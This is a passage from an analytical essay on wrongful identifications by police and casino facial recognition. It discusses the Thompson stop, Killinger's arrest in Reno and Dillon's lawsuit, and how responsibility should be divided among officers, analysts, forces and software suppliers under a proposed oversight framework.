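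The force has continued to expand its use of facial recognition since the April 2026 judgment, most recently by trialling handheld searches.

Thompson's stop shows a weakness in the usual promise that an officer will make the final decision. The officers doubted the alert but checked his identity anyway. Their doubts might appear in a log as a success, because human checking had caught the software's mistake. A rule requiring an officer to review each match would not have helped Thompson, who needed a rule about what officers may do to a person once they doubt the match.

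In November 2026 the Home Office set out plans for a new legal framework for police facial recognition, with a watchdog to oversee how forces use it. For stops like Thompson's, the framework could require officers who doubt an alert to let the person go unless they have another lawful reason to detain them, and to record that reason at the time. A supervisor would learn much more from an entry such as "doubted match, asked for fingerprints" than from a note that officers approached someone.

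To correct individual wrong identifications, a watchdog would need the power to open case files, order a force to recheck a match, and make the force tell the people affected. If it could only review policies and publish findings, it could accurately report that a force's users were accepting blurred pictures, but the people they had misidentified might still not be told.

### Officer, analyst, force or supplier

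The camera recorded Jager making the mistake, which makes him easy to blame. But the city gave him no training in facial recognition, and the custom he described encouraged him to trust the match. Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone fits part of his situation. Still, Jager had information that neither the software nor its designers had. He could see the colour of Killinger's eyes, and he could have asked the casino how often Killinger had used his player's card. It is fair to hold him responsible for ignoring that evidence, and for anything in his report that he knew to be untrue.

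The analyst who runs a search has different responsibilities from the officers who receive the results. The analyst chooses the probe image, sees the other candidates and decides what to pass on, and so should answer for an unsuitable image or a missing warning. Robert Dillon's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) reflects this division by naming the sheriff of Jacksonville, whose office ran the search, as well as the city of Jacksonville Beach and two individuals.

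In Reno, the casino ran the search. Our Town Reno reports that the casino paid Killinger an undisclosed sum to settle a separate lawsuit, which gave him some compensation but no public finding about what went wrong. A police force that accepts matches from businesses relies on searches it did not supervise and records it does not control. It could refuse to act on a match unless the business hands over the original images, the score and the settings, and it could require an officer to check other evidence before arresting anyone.

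The supplier's share of the responsibility is the hardest to judge. Biometric Update reports that nobody has publicly revealed who supplied the Peppermill's software, so outsiders cannot look up its error rates. It is unclear where "100 percent" came from. If the screen displayed that figure, the supplier chose a label that many people would take to mean certainty, but if the guards turned a simple alert into a percentage, the mistake was theirs. The original log or a picture of the screen could show which happened, so one is worth keeping even when everybody agrees that the match was wrong.

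Suppliers should have to answer for misleading labels, unsafe default settings and exaggerated accuracy claims, though they can reasonably say that no software can tell every pair of lookalikes apart and that they do not make arrests. Dillon's lawsuit names no software company. A police force has more bargaining power with a supplier than the person it arrests does, and could use its contract to demand test results and a usable log.

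The force should carry most of the responsibility. It decides whether to buy the software, which matches to accept, who gets trained and what officers must record, and it can change how hundreds of officers work at once. American cities usually pay damages on their officers' behalf anyway. But if only the force pays, officers may have little personal reason to be careful, so the force also needs to discipline people who write false reports or ignore clear evidence.

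A force also has to make somebody responsible for acting when new evidence contradicts a match. It is not clear that anyone in Reno had that job when Killinger's fingerprints came back. Someone with that job would have told the prosecutor that the casino had barred M.E., not Killinger.
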